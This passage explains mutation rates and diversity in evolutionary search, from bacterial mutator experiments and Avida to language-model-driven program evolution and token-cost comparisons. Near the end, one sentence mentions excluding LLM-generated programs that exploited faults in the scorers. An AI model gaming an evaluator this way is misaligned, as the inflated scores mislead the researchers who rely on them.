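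A less obvious problem with roulette-wheel selection is that it weakens as the population improves. In Mitchell's example, the best string scored 6 and the average was 3, so s was 2. In a population of 100-bit strings that average 95 ones, even the perfect string leaves only about 100/95 = 1.05 offspring. The threshold is then about 0.05 flips per copy, a twentieth of the standard rate. A mutation rate that worked at the start of the run would therefore be too high for the search to finish.

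Eigen's condition is about whether a population can keep a good string. In 2010 Per Kristian Lehre developed a general method for proving that populations without elitism will take too long to find one. His condition uses a string's reproduction rate, which is the expected number of times the algorithm picks it as a parent. If this rate stays below eᶜ by a fixed proportion for every string near the target, the population needs exponential time to reach the target, because mutation carries offspring away faster than selection can make up for.

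Doerr (2020) showed in *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* that this boundary is sharp. The running time exceeds every polynomial even if the reproduction rate is below the threshold by a fraction that shrinks only slightly more slowly than 1/√n. For a string of 10,000 bits, 1/√n is 1%.

Doerr also extended the result to random rates, including heavy-tailed ones, by replacing (1 − p)ⁿ with the average chance of an exact copy. For 100 bits and β = 1.5, this average is about 18%, so the best string needs about 5.5 offspring to survive, compared with 2.7 at a fixed rate of 1/n. Without elitism, heavy-tailed rates therefore require roughly twice the selection pressure.

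Living things have no elitism either, but they copy their genes very accurately. Belavkin and colleagues cite a typical figure for DNA-based organisms of one mutation in every 300 copies of the genome. A genome copied that accurately could persist, by Eigen's condition, with an advantage of only about 0.3%, and the advantage it needs is even smaller because many mutations are harmless. Organisms can therefore mutate much faster without reaching the threshold, and some bacterial lineages, known as mutators, do.

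## Experiments with high mutation rates in bacteria and programs

Biologists can raise a bacterium's mutation rate a hundredfold by disabling a single gene for DNA repair. Natural mutations also disable repair genes, and offspring inherit the higher rate, so selection can act on it. In experiments with bacteria and self-copying computer programs, researchers have both imposed high mutation rates and let the rates evolve. High rates helped most in new environments where large improvements were still available, and the advantage faded as those improvements ran out. When programs inherited their own mutation rates, selection often reduced the rates so far that adaptation nearly stopped.

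### Mutators in Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. In his long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), they have grown ever since in identical flasks, on a small daily ration of sugar. The bacteria reproduce without sex, and each day the laboratory moves 1% of every population to fresh food.

Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Lenski reported in 1997 that three of the populations had become mutators, with mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's. The mutators appeared at about generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500 (Sniegowski 2017). By generation 50,000 there were six, according to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*. The cause was damage to genes that repair DNA or remove molecules that harm it. One of these genes, *mutS*, helps correct mismatched letters after DNA is copied. Another,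 *mutT*, breaks down damaged building blocks before they can enter the DNA.

The ancestor makes only about 0.0005 point mutations (changes to a single DNA letter) each time it copies its genome. A mutator makes about a hundred times as many, or 0.05, so 95% of its offspring still have no new ones. The LTEE team estimates that the extra harmful mutations put a mutator at a disadvantage of only about 1%.

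That disadvantage is enough for selection to remove most mutators, but repair genes keep breaking, at a rate of between one in a million and one in 100,000 per generation. Dividing that rate by the 1% disadvantage gives mutators a steady share of 0.01% to 0.1% of the population. These few mutators compete with all the normal cells to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over the flask. The broken repair gene does nothing useful for the cell, but without sex it stays attached to any beneficial mutation that arises in the same cell and spreads with it, a process biologists call hitchhiking.

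In an example from the LTEE's account, mutators make up 0.05% of the population. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next winner, so together they produce it about 5% of the time. After 14 takeovers, the chance that a mutator has won at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If mutators start at 0.1% of the population, the chance passes 50% after 8 takeovers. If they start at 0.01%, that takes about 70 takeovers.

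Mutators are hard to displace once they have produced a successful mutant. When they reach 1% of the population, they have an even chance of producing the next one, and at 50% the odds are 100 to 1 in their favour.

A high mutation rate becomes less of an advantage when the population has less left to gain. In a constant environment, improvement slows down, and eventually avoiding harmful mutations helps about as much as finding another good one. Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, studied this in one of the 12 populations, where a *mutT* mutation had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two separate lineages then acquired mutations in another gene, *mutY*, that cut the rate by 40–60%, and they displaced the original mutators. According to the LTEE's account, this removed about half of the 1% disadvantage. *Divergent Evolution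 of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that mutations also began to accumulate more slowly in three of the other mutator populations.

### Competition between beneficial mutations

A mutator can take over a population without making it adapt much faster. Suppose one cell acquires a mutation that raises its growth by 5%, and another acquires one that raises it by 10%. Because the bacteria reproduce asexually, no descendant can inherit both mutations. The second lineage outgrows the first, and the 5% improvement is lost unless it arises again in the second lineage. This competition, called clonal interference, limits how much a large population can gain from extra mutations. Even at the ancestral rate, 500 million bacteria produce about 250,000 new point mutations per generation. A mutator population produces more beneficial mutations, so the next one to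 spread through it may be somewhat better, but most of the others are still lost.

In *Diminishing Returns from Mutation Supply Rate in Asexual Populations* (1999), Arjan de Visser, Clifford Zeyl and colleagues compared *E. coli* populations that differed in mutation rate, size and how well they already suited their environment. A higher mutation rate sped up adaptation appreciably only in populations that were small or well adapted from the start. Beneficial mutations were rare enough in those populations to slow adaptation, whereas large, poorly adapted populations already had plenty of them.

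The second half of that finding is compatible with the idea that mutators do best in new environments. A mutator lineage can reach the next improvement before its normal neighbours even when a population without mutators would have found an equally good one almost as soon.

Very high mutation rates can slow adaptation. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018), Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues engineered strains with four mutation rates, the highest about 100 times normal, and let them evolve for 3,000 generations. They then tested how well the evolved populations grew in the original environment and in more than 90 new chemical environments. Populations with modestly raised rates adapted faster than those with the normal rate and outgrew their ancestors in some of the new environments. Some populations with the highest rate adapted less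 than those with the normal rate and grew poorly in all the new environments, although they had the most genetic diversity. Their mutation rates also fell sharply during the experiment.

This kind of fall in mutation rate makes long experiments harder to interpret. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* found that mutators ended up no fitter than normal bacteria, but by then their mutation rates had moved towards the normal one, which may partly explain why they had no advantage.

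### Mutators in the mouse gut

Antoine Giraud and colleagues let *E. coli* with a defective *mutS* gene colonise the guts of mice, a more complicated environment than a flask of sugar, and tracked the bacteria by counting them in droppings. Genome Biology's *Benefits of mutation* (2001) reports that these mutators gained an advantage within the first two weeks. The original paper, *Costs and benefits of high mutation rates* (2001), attributes this to faster adaptation and reports that the benefit disappeared once the bacteria had adapted.

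The mutators had meanwhile accumulated mutations that made no difference in the mouse gut but were often harmful elsewhere. They also competed less well when they had to colonise a new mouse, even though it was similar to the old one. Selection within the gut could not remove mutations that were harmful only during the move to the next gut. Similarly, on the artificial landscapes, a search with a high mutation rate spoils bits that the score does not yet reward.

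Mutators in the laboratory lose unused abilities too. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* found that they came to perform worse outside the environment in which they had evolved, even when their populations were large. Yet mutators can make up more than 1% of bacteria in nature, and they seem to be especially common among pathogens.

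Antibiotics may be one reason mutator genes spread in bacteria. In treated mice, the drugs selected for resistant bacteria and also for the mutator genes that had produced the resistance. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* models resistance as a series of mutations, each of which increases growth in the presence of the drug. Each step then gives mutators another chance to acquire the next mutation before other bacteria do.

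The disadvantages of a high mutation rate can take a long time to appear. In *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020) found *E. coli* in the mouse gut with mutation rates up to 1,000 times normal. These lineages coexisted with ordinary ones for more than 1,000 generations. By then some lineages carried four mutations and others more than 600. Ramiro and colleagues infer that a typical harmful mutation reduced fitness by no more than 0.01% per generation, so 600 of them would add up to a disadvantage of only about 6%. A second mutation, in the enzyme that copies DNA, helped to stabilise the mutators' fitness. The loss of advantage that Giraud and colleagues saw therefore doesn't show how long mutators generally last in a gut.

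### Digital organisms

Researchers cannot easily test in bacteria whether an evolved mutation rate is the best one, because they would have to run the same population at many other rates for thousands of generations. This is practical with computer programs. In Avida, a research platform for digital evolution, the organisms are short programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space.

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) started each run with 3,600 identical programs, each 100 instructions long. A program could earn rewards for performing 77 logical operations on numbers, such as marking the positions where two strings of bits agree. Each operation it performed doubled its running speed, which helped it reproduce faster.

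The team first fixed the mutation rate at one of 15 values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, and ran each setting 50 times for about 15,000 generations. The best long-term rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome. They then let each program inherit its own rate, with small random changes, in runs that started with rates far above or far below the best one. The table shows their average results, converted into doublings of the ancestor's fitness.

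| Mutation rate | Final fitness (log₁₀) | Equivalent doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at the best long-term value | 14.45 | 48 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

In the runs that began at 10, selection lowered the mutation rate past the best value. Clune and colleagues also tried other ancestors, changing environments, and a bias towards increases in the rate, but the evolved rates were too low every time.

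This happened because harmful mutations do their damage at once, while useful ones may take hundreds of generations to appear. Programs that never mutated could not improve, yet they won all 50 contests against otherwise identical programs with the best long-term mutation rate, in under 40 generations. Programs with mutation rates of 1.0 and 2.2 also beat those with the best long-term rate in every contest, within 800 generations.

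To find out when selection does produce the best mutation rate, the researchers replaced the programs with strings of ten letters, each A or B. Fitness depended on the number of Bs, and every 300 generations the environment switched between rewarding Bs and penalising them. The mutation rate evolved to nearly its best value when the fitness landscape was smooth or had only a narrow valley of low fitness between its two peaks. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell.

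Clune and colleagues then ran contests between the best long-term mutation rate, 0.24, and a rate of 0.06 in a landscape with a valley three steps wide. When all the strings started on the lower peak, the higher rate had taken over within 300 generations in 149 of 250 contests and the lower rate in 24, while the rest were undecided. To remove the wait for a crossing, they started one string with the higher rate on the far side of the valley. The higher rate then won 242 contests and the lower rate won none.

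Selection raised the mutation rate in Lenski's flasks and lowered it in Avida. The amount of immediate damage from mutations probably explains much of the difference. Lenski's mutators make about one mutation in every 20 copies and lose 1% of their fitness. At the best rate in Avida, fewer than one copy in 100 is exact, so a lineage constantly produces damaged offspring.

A population can survive at high mutation rates only if many altered copies still work. In *Evolution of Digital Organisms at High Mutation Rates Leads to Survival of the Flattest* (2001), Claus Wilke and colleagues showed that selection can favour this robustness over fast copying. They evolved each of 40 ancestral programs twice, once at a low mutation rate and once at four times that rate. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-rate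 population. The researchers then made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

At high mutation rates, a program's success depends on how many of its offspring work. If the fast program makes ten copies and 30% of them work, it leaves three working offspring. If a slower one makes six copies and 60% of them work, it leaves 3.6. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, which re-examined these experiments, likewise concludes that adaptation to high mutation rates produces programs that are less fit but very robust. "Flattest" in the original paper's title refers to the landscape around the robust program, where small changes to the program barely change its score.

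### Algorithms that set their own rate

In Ingo Rechenberg's evolution strategies, mutation adds a random amount to each number in a list, so the setting to adjust is the typical size of the step. Rechenberg proposed a simple rule for adjusting it during a run. In the version that Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, used for comparison, it works like this:

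1. Mutate the current candidates using the present step size.
2. Count the share of mutations that improved the score.
3. If the share is more than one fifth, double the step size; otherwise halve it.
4. Repeat with the next generation.

On a smooth slope, about half of all tiny steps go uphill, so a high success rate means the steps are needlessly small, while a low one usually means they overshoot. Rechenberg chose one fifth as a compromise between the best success rates on two simple landscapes, and other landscapes can need a different figure. The rule also works badly at a local optimum. Nearly all small steps fail there, so the rule keeps halving the step size, although only a larger step could escape.

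Self-adaptation needs no target. Each candidate carries its own step size, which the algorithm mutates slightly and selects together with the candidate. Similarly, a bacterium inherits its mutation rate along with the genes that rate affects. Self-adaptation also has the weakness that Clune and colleagues found in Avida. Since most mutations are harmful, a candidate that barely changes has the best chance of keeping its score, so step sizes can shrink towards zero and stop the search. Setting a minimum does not reliably solve this, because a minimum large enough for early exploration may be too large for fine-tuning at the end.

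Kumar and colleagues keep the step sizes in a separate population. With 101 candidates and ten step sizes, for example, one generation goes as follows:

1. Choose parents from the better candidates, and set the single best one aside unchanged.
2. Divide the other 100 parents into ten groups and give each group one step size.
3. Mutate every parent and score its child.
4. Rate each step size by the best improvement from parent to child in its group.
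5. Keep the best step size, and make the other nine by slightly changing copies of the top-rated ones.

The important choice, made in the fourth step, is whether to judge each group of children by its average or its best result. Suppose the children from small steps range from slightly worse to slightly better, while those from large steps are mostly much worse, with one much better. The small steps would have the better average, but the large steps would have produced the best child. Because the algorithm keeps its best candidates and discards the failures, one large success helps it more than a good average.

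Kumar and colleagues also show why the best step size under this rule cannot be zero while there is still a slope to climb. Over short distances the landscape is nearly a straight slope of steepness g, so steps of size σ change the score by random amounts that average zero and have a standard deviation of σg. The average gives no reason to prefer one small step size over another. But the best of ten such changes is, on average, an improvement of about

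1.54 σg,

which grows with σ until the steps are too long for the slope to be a good guide. At the top of a local peak g is zero, and this guarantee no longer applies.

On six standard test functions with 2 to 1,000 variables, the group method beat the other practical methods in almost all cases. Kumar and colleagues also estimated the best long-term step size by repeatedly running the search 100 generations ahead with different values. The group method's step sizes stayed close to this estimate, while those of self-adaptation did so only on relatively smooth functions. When the researchers rated step sizes by the group average instead, the group method performed worse.

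The method did worse than the one-fifth rule when evolving neural networks to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. It also failed on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Kumar and colleagues suggest that rewards in MountainCar were too rare. If no child in any group improves its score, the method cannot rate the step sizes.

Belavkin and colleagues had instead used a second genetic algorithm to evolve a rule that sets a sequence's mutation rate from its fitness. The evolved rules closely matched one the researchers had derived from theory, in which each letter mutates with a probability equal to the share of observed sequences that score better. A sequence that outscores 90% of the others would change about a tenth of its letters, and the best one would not change at all. The tests used landscapes where fitness depends closely on the distance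 from the best sequence, so they do not show how well the rule would work on landscapes with the wide valleys that misled selection in Avida.

### Conditions under which a high rate paid

Later experiments with bacteria show that a population can evolve a high mutation rate and later lose it. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* followed *E. coli* as it evolved tolerance to ethanol. The tolerant lines became mutators, but their mutation rates fell quickly when the researchers held the ethanol concentration constant. Sequencing showed that the damaged repair genes had not changed back, so other mutations had probably compensated for them.

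Bacteria can evolve such substitutes even when the original gene cannot be restored. In *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli*, a strain from a urinary infection lacked eight letters of its *mutS* gene. Within 1,500 generations it had produced variants that still had the deletion but mutated at less than one thirty-fifth of the strain's original rate. The researchers suspect that the rate fell as a side effect of selection for changes that helped the bacteria grow, such as better protection against chemicals that damage DNA. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* also found that lower rates evolved quickly in bacteria engineered to lack a whole DNA repair system.

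The lineages that benefited from a high mutation rate had usually just encountered a new environment or stress, and one or a few mutations could greatly improve their fitness. A new environment was not enough without such improvements available. In Avida, the lowest mutation rate gave the highest fitness during the first 50 generations, and the best long-term rate gave the highest fitness only from about generation 230. A high rate could also help a whole population without a new environment, since de Visser and colleagues saw the clearest gains where beneficial mutations were scarce.

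The third condition was a way to lower the mutation rate later, and the LTEE's account suggests that bacteria benefit more from lowering it in stages. A mutator that halves its rate removes half of the 1% disadvantage and still produces beneficial mutations 50 times as fast as the ancestor. Returning to the ancestral rate in one step would remove only another half a percent, and the bacteria would lose nearly all of those beneficial mutations. An engineer running an evolutionary algorithm can simply lower the rate on a schedule.

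## Keeping a population varied

Mutation adds differences to a population, and selection removes them. A population stays varied only if useful alternatives appear before copies of the current best candidate replace everything else. On many fitness landscapes they don't, and raising the mutation rate is a poor solution because it also damages good candidates. Most remedies change which candidates compete with each other or what the algorithm rewards.

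### Takeover and escape

Foxabbott describes an evolutionary algorithm in terms of two lengths of time. The takeover time is how long selection takes to fill the population with copies of the best candidate. The other is how long variation takes to produce something both different and useful. If takeover happens first, the whole population is effectively a single candidate.

The takeover time is easy to work out for a simple scheme. Suppose a population has 100 strings, and at each step the algorithm draws two at random and overwrites the worse one with a copy of the better one. If i strings are already copies of the best, their number grows only when the draw pairs one of them with some other string, which has probability 2i(100 − i)/100². Adding up the expected waits from i = 1 to i = 99 gives

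100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99),

or about 518 steps. Rudolph proved the general formula in 2000. If the algorithm draws three strings and overwrites the worst of them with the best, takeover needs a third fewer steps, about 345.

Mutation is much slower unless the next improvement is very close. For strings of 100 bits at the standard rate of 1/n, a copy makes one particular flip and no other about once in 270 attempts. Two particular flips take about 27,000 attempts, and three take about 2.7 million. If the way out of a local optimum is two flips away, selection therefore fills the population about 50 times sooner than mutation finds the exit. (The formula ignores mutation, which spoils nearly two thirds of the copies at this rate and so slows the takeover, but nowhere near fiftyfold.)

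Takeover also makes crossover useless, because crossing two identical parents can only reproduce them. In the earlier example of the five-bit gap, suppose two parents each have five zeros, all in different places. A crossover that takes each bit at random from either parent produces the string of all ones with probability 1/2¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts, whereas mutation alone needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ copies at the standard rate. Foxabbott cites a 2016 proof that crossover in a deliberately varied population cuts the time to cross a gap of fixed width k from order nᵏ to order n log n.

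Enlarging the population fails to keep it varied on some very simple landscapes. One is TwoMax, where a string of bits scores its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger, which gives two equal hills with peaks at all ones and all zeros. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews proofs about an elitist algorithm that picks a random parent, adds one mutated copy and discards the worst string. With a fairly small population, the algorithm almost never finds both peaks, because the strings on one hill die out and a copy would then have to flip every bit to reach the other peak. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to every population size bounded by a power of the string length n, and shows that the strings on one hill take over soon after the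 start, long before the population is near either peak. The search therefore settles on a hill with very little evidence about which is higher. In a variant where one hill is lower, it ends up on the lower one about half the time, unless that hill is so short that it offers little competition.

Their remedy is to draw a few candidates and breed from the worst of them. Elitism already protects the best strings, so they do not need extra offspring. Breeding from the worst beat picking parents at random on two standard problems, satisfying logical conditions and packing a knapsack. But on the logical problem, separate runs of a single-candidate algorithm did better still.

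### Islands

One way to prevent takeover is to let each child compete only with its own parent. A population of ten then consists of ten independent lineages. On TwoMax, each lineage is equally likely to climb either hill, so the population reaches both peaks with probability 1 − 1/2⁹, or 99.8%. But the lineages cannot share progress, so one that gets stuck remains stuck.

An island model allows some contact:

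1. Divide the population into subpopulations, called islands, and run a separate evolutionary algorithm on each.
2. After a fixed number of generations, send copies of selected candidates from each island to its neighbours.
3. On each island, select among the residents and the immigrants.
4. Let the islands evolve separately until the next migration.

Sudholt describes a landscape on which this contact is essential. The string consists of blocks that the search must solve in order. In each block it can collect either ones or zeros, which score equally well at first, but zeros soon lead to a dead end. A single run has about an even chance of collecting ones in each block, so only about one run in a million gets through 20 blocks. Both independent runs and one large population need exponential time. Islands that exchange candidates at the right interval need on the order of n² generations,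 because islands on the right path take over those that are stuck. If they exchange candidates before the dead end has begun to matter, an island on the wrong path can overwrite one on the right path.

Frequent migration can also remove most of the benefit of having islands. In another of Sudholt's examples, the task is to find a route that uses every link of a network exactly once, and the network is two loops that touch at one point. With m links, a search that turns into the second loop at the right moment needs on the order of m³ steps. A third of the time it closes the first loop instead, and then needs on the order of m⁴. With 1,000 links and seven islands that rarely communicate, the chance that all seven close the first loop too early is small enough to keep the average time on the order of m³. If they communicate often, the route from the first island to take either turn may replace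 the routes on all the others, and the average time rises to nearly m⁴ even with very many islands.

### Novelty search

Islands still select for the same score, which is a problem when pursuing a higher score leads the search away from a solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls such objectives deceptive. Its example is a simulated robot that has to get through a maze. If the fitness function rewards ending up close to the goal, the search gets stuck in a dead end just short of it, because leaving the dead end means moving away from the goal.

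Novelty search ignores the goal except to recognise when a candidate has reached it:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour, which in the maze is the robot's final position.
2. Calculate its novelty, the average distance from this behaviour to the most similar ones in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. Choose parents by novelty instead of fitness.
4. Add the most novel behaviours to the archive, so that returning to old places earns little.

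In the harder of two mazes, the search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. Both evolved the robots' neural networks in the same way. A closed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can end up, and once the easier ones have been reached, a robot can reach new ones only by steering around more walls, so rewarding new positions also rewards better navigation.

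### MAP-Elites and the damaged robot

Novelty search has no reason to prefer a good candidate to a bad one that does something equally new. Quality diversity methods look for both, by keeping the best candidate of each of many different kinds. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described one of the simplest, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015):

1. Choose a few traits and divide the range of each into intervals, which produces a grid of cells.
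2. Score some random candidates and place each in the cell that matches its traits.
3. Copy a candidate from a randomly chosen filled cell, with changes, and measure the child's traits and score.
4. Put the child in its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate; otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 3.

This is elitism applied separately to each cell. A candidate can replace only the occupant of its own cell, so even a very good one can't take over the population. According to Liu and colleagues, AlphaEvolve selects its programs with a version of MAP-Elites.

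Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used such a grid to help a six-legged robot walk after it was damaged, in *Robots That Can Adapt like Animals* (2015). The traits were the fractions of time that each leg spent on the ground. With five levels for each leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and a search in simulation filled about 13,000 of them, each with the fastest gait it found.

The simulated robot was undamaged, so the scores in the grid were only a first guess at how well each gait would work on a damaged one. After an injury, the real robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured its actual speed. It then revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones, and tried the next most promising. It stopped when a gait it had tried was nearly as fast as the best speed still predicted for any gait. Without diagnosing what had broken, the robot found a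 working gait after each of five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, usually in less than two minutes.

If the search had kept only the fastest gait, the robot would have had no other gait to try when that one stopped working. The grid was useful because many of its gaits did not rely much on any particular leg.

### Language models that repeat themselves

All these methods rely on variation to keep supplying new candidates to preserve, which may not happen when a language model writes the changes. In the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, most of the 300-step mutation chains kept returning to the same program skeletons even without selection, so takeover cannot explain the repetition.

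They gave 50 differently worded instructions to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and started each from three programs. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons. They then ran four of the instructions 30 times each. The table shows the average number of different programs and skeletons per chain, with random branch replacement for comparison.

| Instruction | Programs | Skeletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
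| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (random branch replacement) | 270 | 143 |

The first instruction almost matched the random operator, but only a few of the 50 came close. Instructions that meant nearly the same thing could give very different results, so Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing a prompt without selection before using it in a search.

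Variety also depended on the model. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 contained six programs that all had the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons, more than the random operator's average. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. The problem may be smaller in stronger models, but these comparisons are only a rough guide because they used one chain per instruction for each model.

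The study also used only one small language and measured only the form of the programs. Two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently, for example if one turns left at a wall and the other turns right. Selection might push a search out of these loops, but the experiment was designed not to test that.

### Small edits and redesigns

A model can make a small or a large change when prompted, but the size of an edit to the code is a poor guide to its effect. Changing "greater than" to "less than" can reverse nearly everything a program does, and a complete rewrite may leave its behavior unchanged. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) trained a language model to control the size of the effect directly.

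Their programs trade stock-index, silver and government-bond futures. Every hour, a program gives four yes-or-no signals for opening and closing positions. The distance between a parent and its child is the fraction of hours in which their signals differ. For the training data, Siper and colleagues labelled distances below about 0.17 low, those above about 0.47 high, and those in between medium.

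The model edits a plain-language description of the trading rule, then translates it into runnable code. To make training examples, the researchers damaged good programs step by step and reversed the sequence, so that each change was an improvement of known size. They then trained the model on pairs of children from the same parent to prefer the child whose distance from the parent better matched the requested strength.

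After this training, the rank correlation between the requested strength and the measured distance averaged 0.82, compared with 0.31 when the model had learned only from labelled examples and 0.02 when the strength was just a word in the prompt. The share of edits that changed a numerical setting fell from 86% at low strength to fewer than 1% at high strength, where the model mostly swapped market indicators, reversed comparisons or restructured the rule.

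Siper and colleagues ran 252 searches of 1,000 evaluations each, 36 for each of seven methods of making changes. The table covers four of these methods. Scores are Sharpe ratios, which divide a strategy's return by its variability. The middle column shows the best score so far, averaged over the whole search, on the data that guided selection. The last column shows the final programs' average score on later data.

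| Source of changes | Best score during search | Score on later data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language edits, with preference training | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Language edits, labelled examples only | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Code edits, with preference training | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Hand-designed random code edits | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The fully trained model found high-scoring programs faster than the other three. All three differences were statistically significant, but the difference from code edits only narrowly so. The faster search did not clearly produce better trading rules. On later data, the model trained only on labelled examples had a slightly higher average, though Siper and colleagues treat the differences on that data as descriptive. The strength of each change was set at random, so the results do not show when a large change is worth making.

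EvoX, the system built by Liu and colleagues, makes that choice during the search. It uses three kinds of request: local refinement, for small edits that preserve the program's structure; structural variation, for a redesign; and free-form variation, for changes of any kind. A separate program, the search strategy, picks the parent, the kind of request and any other programs to show the model.

EvoX checks its progress after every tenth of the budget. If the best score has barely improved, a language model rewrites the search strategy, using the results of earlier strategies and a summary of the population. The summary includes how widely scores vary, how long ago the last real improvement came and which parents the search has been reusing. EvoX keeps the archive of candidate programs, so the new strategy can build on everything found so far.

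In one run of 100 rounds, EvoX evolved a filter meant to remove noise from a signal without lagging behind it. It began by picking parents at random and allowing free-form edits, which raised the score from 0.499 to 0.530. Refining the best program then achieved little because that program was only a simple moving average. From round 40, EvoX prompted the model with programs that had complementary strengths, such as a smooth filter and a fast one, and the score rose by 0.119. At round 60 it turned to redesigns and to parents it had rarely used, which added another 0.056. By round 90, redesigns were mostly making programs worse, and returning to small edits added 0.022.

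The order varied between tasks. In packing circles into a square, free-form edits produced almost all the gain in the first 21 rounds. In placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, most of the later gains came from refinement. EvoX often changed the choice of parents and the kind of edit at the same time, so these runs cannot show how much each contributed.

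### Variety that solves nothing

Any method that rewards or protects difference needs a definition of difference, and a poor one can fill a population with useless variety. On TwoMax, an algorithm can avoid storing the same string twice, but Sudholt shows that a small population still fails to find both peaks. The string of 100 zeros has 100 neighbours that each contain a single 1. These neighbours are all different, but they are near the top of the same hill, and they crowd out strings on the other hill just as identical copies would.

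Another method, fitness sharing, lowers a string's score when the population contains similar ones. If it measures similarity by the number of ones, three strings are enough to find both peaks efficiently. Some even move back down the first hill, because sharing lowers their scores less when they are farther from the others. But choosing this measure required knowing in advance that the number of ones mattered on this landscape. Counting the positions at which two strings differ requires no such knowledge, but Corus and colleagues note that experiments found sharing inefficient with that measure.

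Novelty search has the same weakness. It lost most of its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed the maze's outer wall, because a robot could always end up somewhere new by driving further from the maze.

MAP-Elites depends just as heavily on the traits that define its grid. If Cully and colleagues had sorted gaits by something unrelated to the legs, the robot could have had thousands of gaits that all relied on the leg that broke. Adding traits helps only up to a point, since 20 traits with five levels each give about 95 trillion cells. Nearly every candidate would then have its own cell, so candidates would almost never compete. Even a manageable grid can slow a search that needs only one good answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the triangle problem, a fixed MAP-Elites strategy lagged behind strategies that kept refining the few best programs.

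## Evolution against simpler search at equal cost

A language model can often write a good program at the first attempt, so one way to get a better program is independent sampling, which means asking many times and keeping the best answer. Each program is written from the task description alone, so it inherits nothing from earlier programs, and selection happens only once, at the end. If an evolutionary algorithm can't beat independent sampling at the same cost, its inheritance and repeated selection aren't worthwhile. In recent comparisons, building on earlier programs helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. There is much weaker evidence that programs improve because of the archives, islands and other mechanisms that many systems add.

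### The cost of a proposal

Researchers usually compare search methods at an equal number of candidate programs, as if every program took the same number of tokens to generate. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens used. They analysed logs of 600 runs on five tasks with three evolutionary systems: OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve), EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each system made 40 runs of 200 rounds on each task, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writing the changes. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 independent programs per task.

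An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, while an independent program used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, the proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens. Most of the difference comes from the prompt. A request for an edit contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run, whereas an independent request contains only the task description. The evolutionary systems also made 1.3 to 1.8 calls to the model per proposal, because some calls failed and others steered the search. Comparing the methods at an equal number of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens. Such a comparison can also be unfair between evolutionary systems. On the Heilbronn problem, the earlier task of placing points to avoid small triangles, an AdaEvolve proposal used 1.9 times as many tokens as an OpenEvolve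 one.

To compare the methods using the same number of tokens, Oved and colleagues split B tokens equally among k evolutionary runs. They picked the k with the highest expected best score and compared that score with the expected best score among all the programs that could be sampled independently with B tokens. The table shows evolution's score divided by sampling's, excluding programs that exploited faults in the scorers.

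| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve | All three at equal proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heilbronn problem | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.31–1.33 |
| Planning data broadcasts (Cloudcast) | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.02–1.06 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.03–1.04 |
| Running a language-model service (PRISM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

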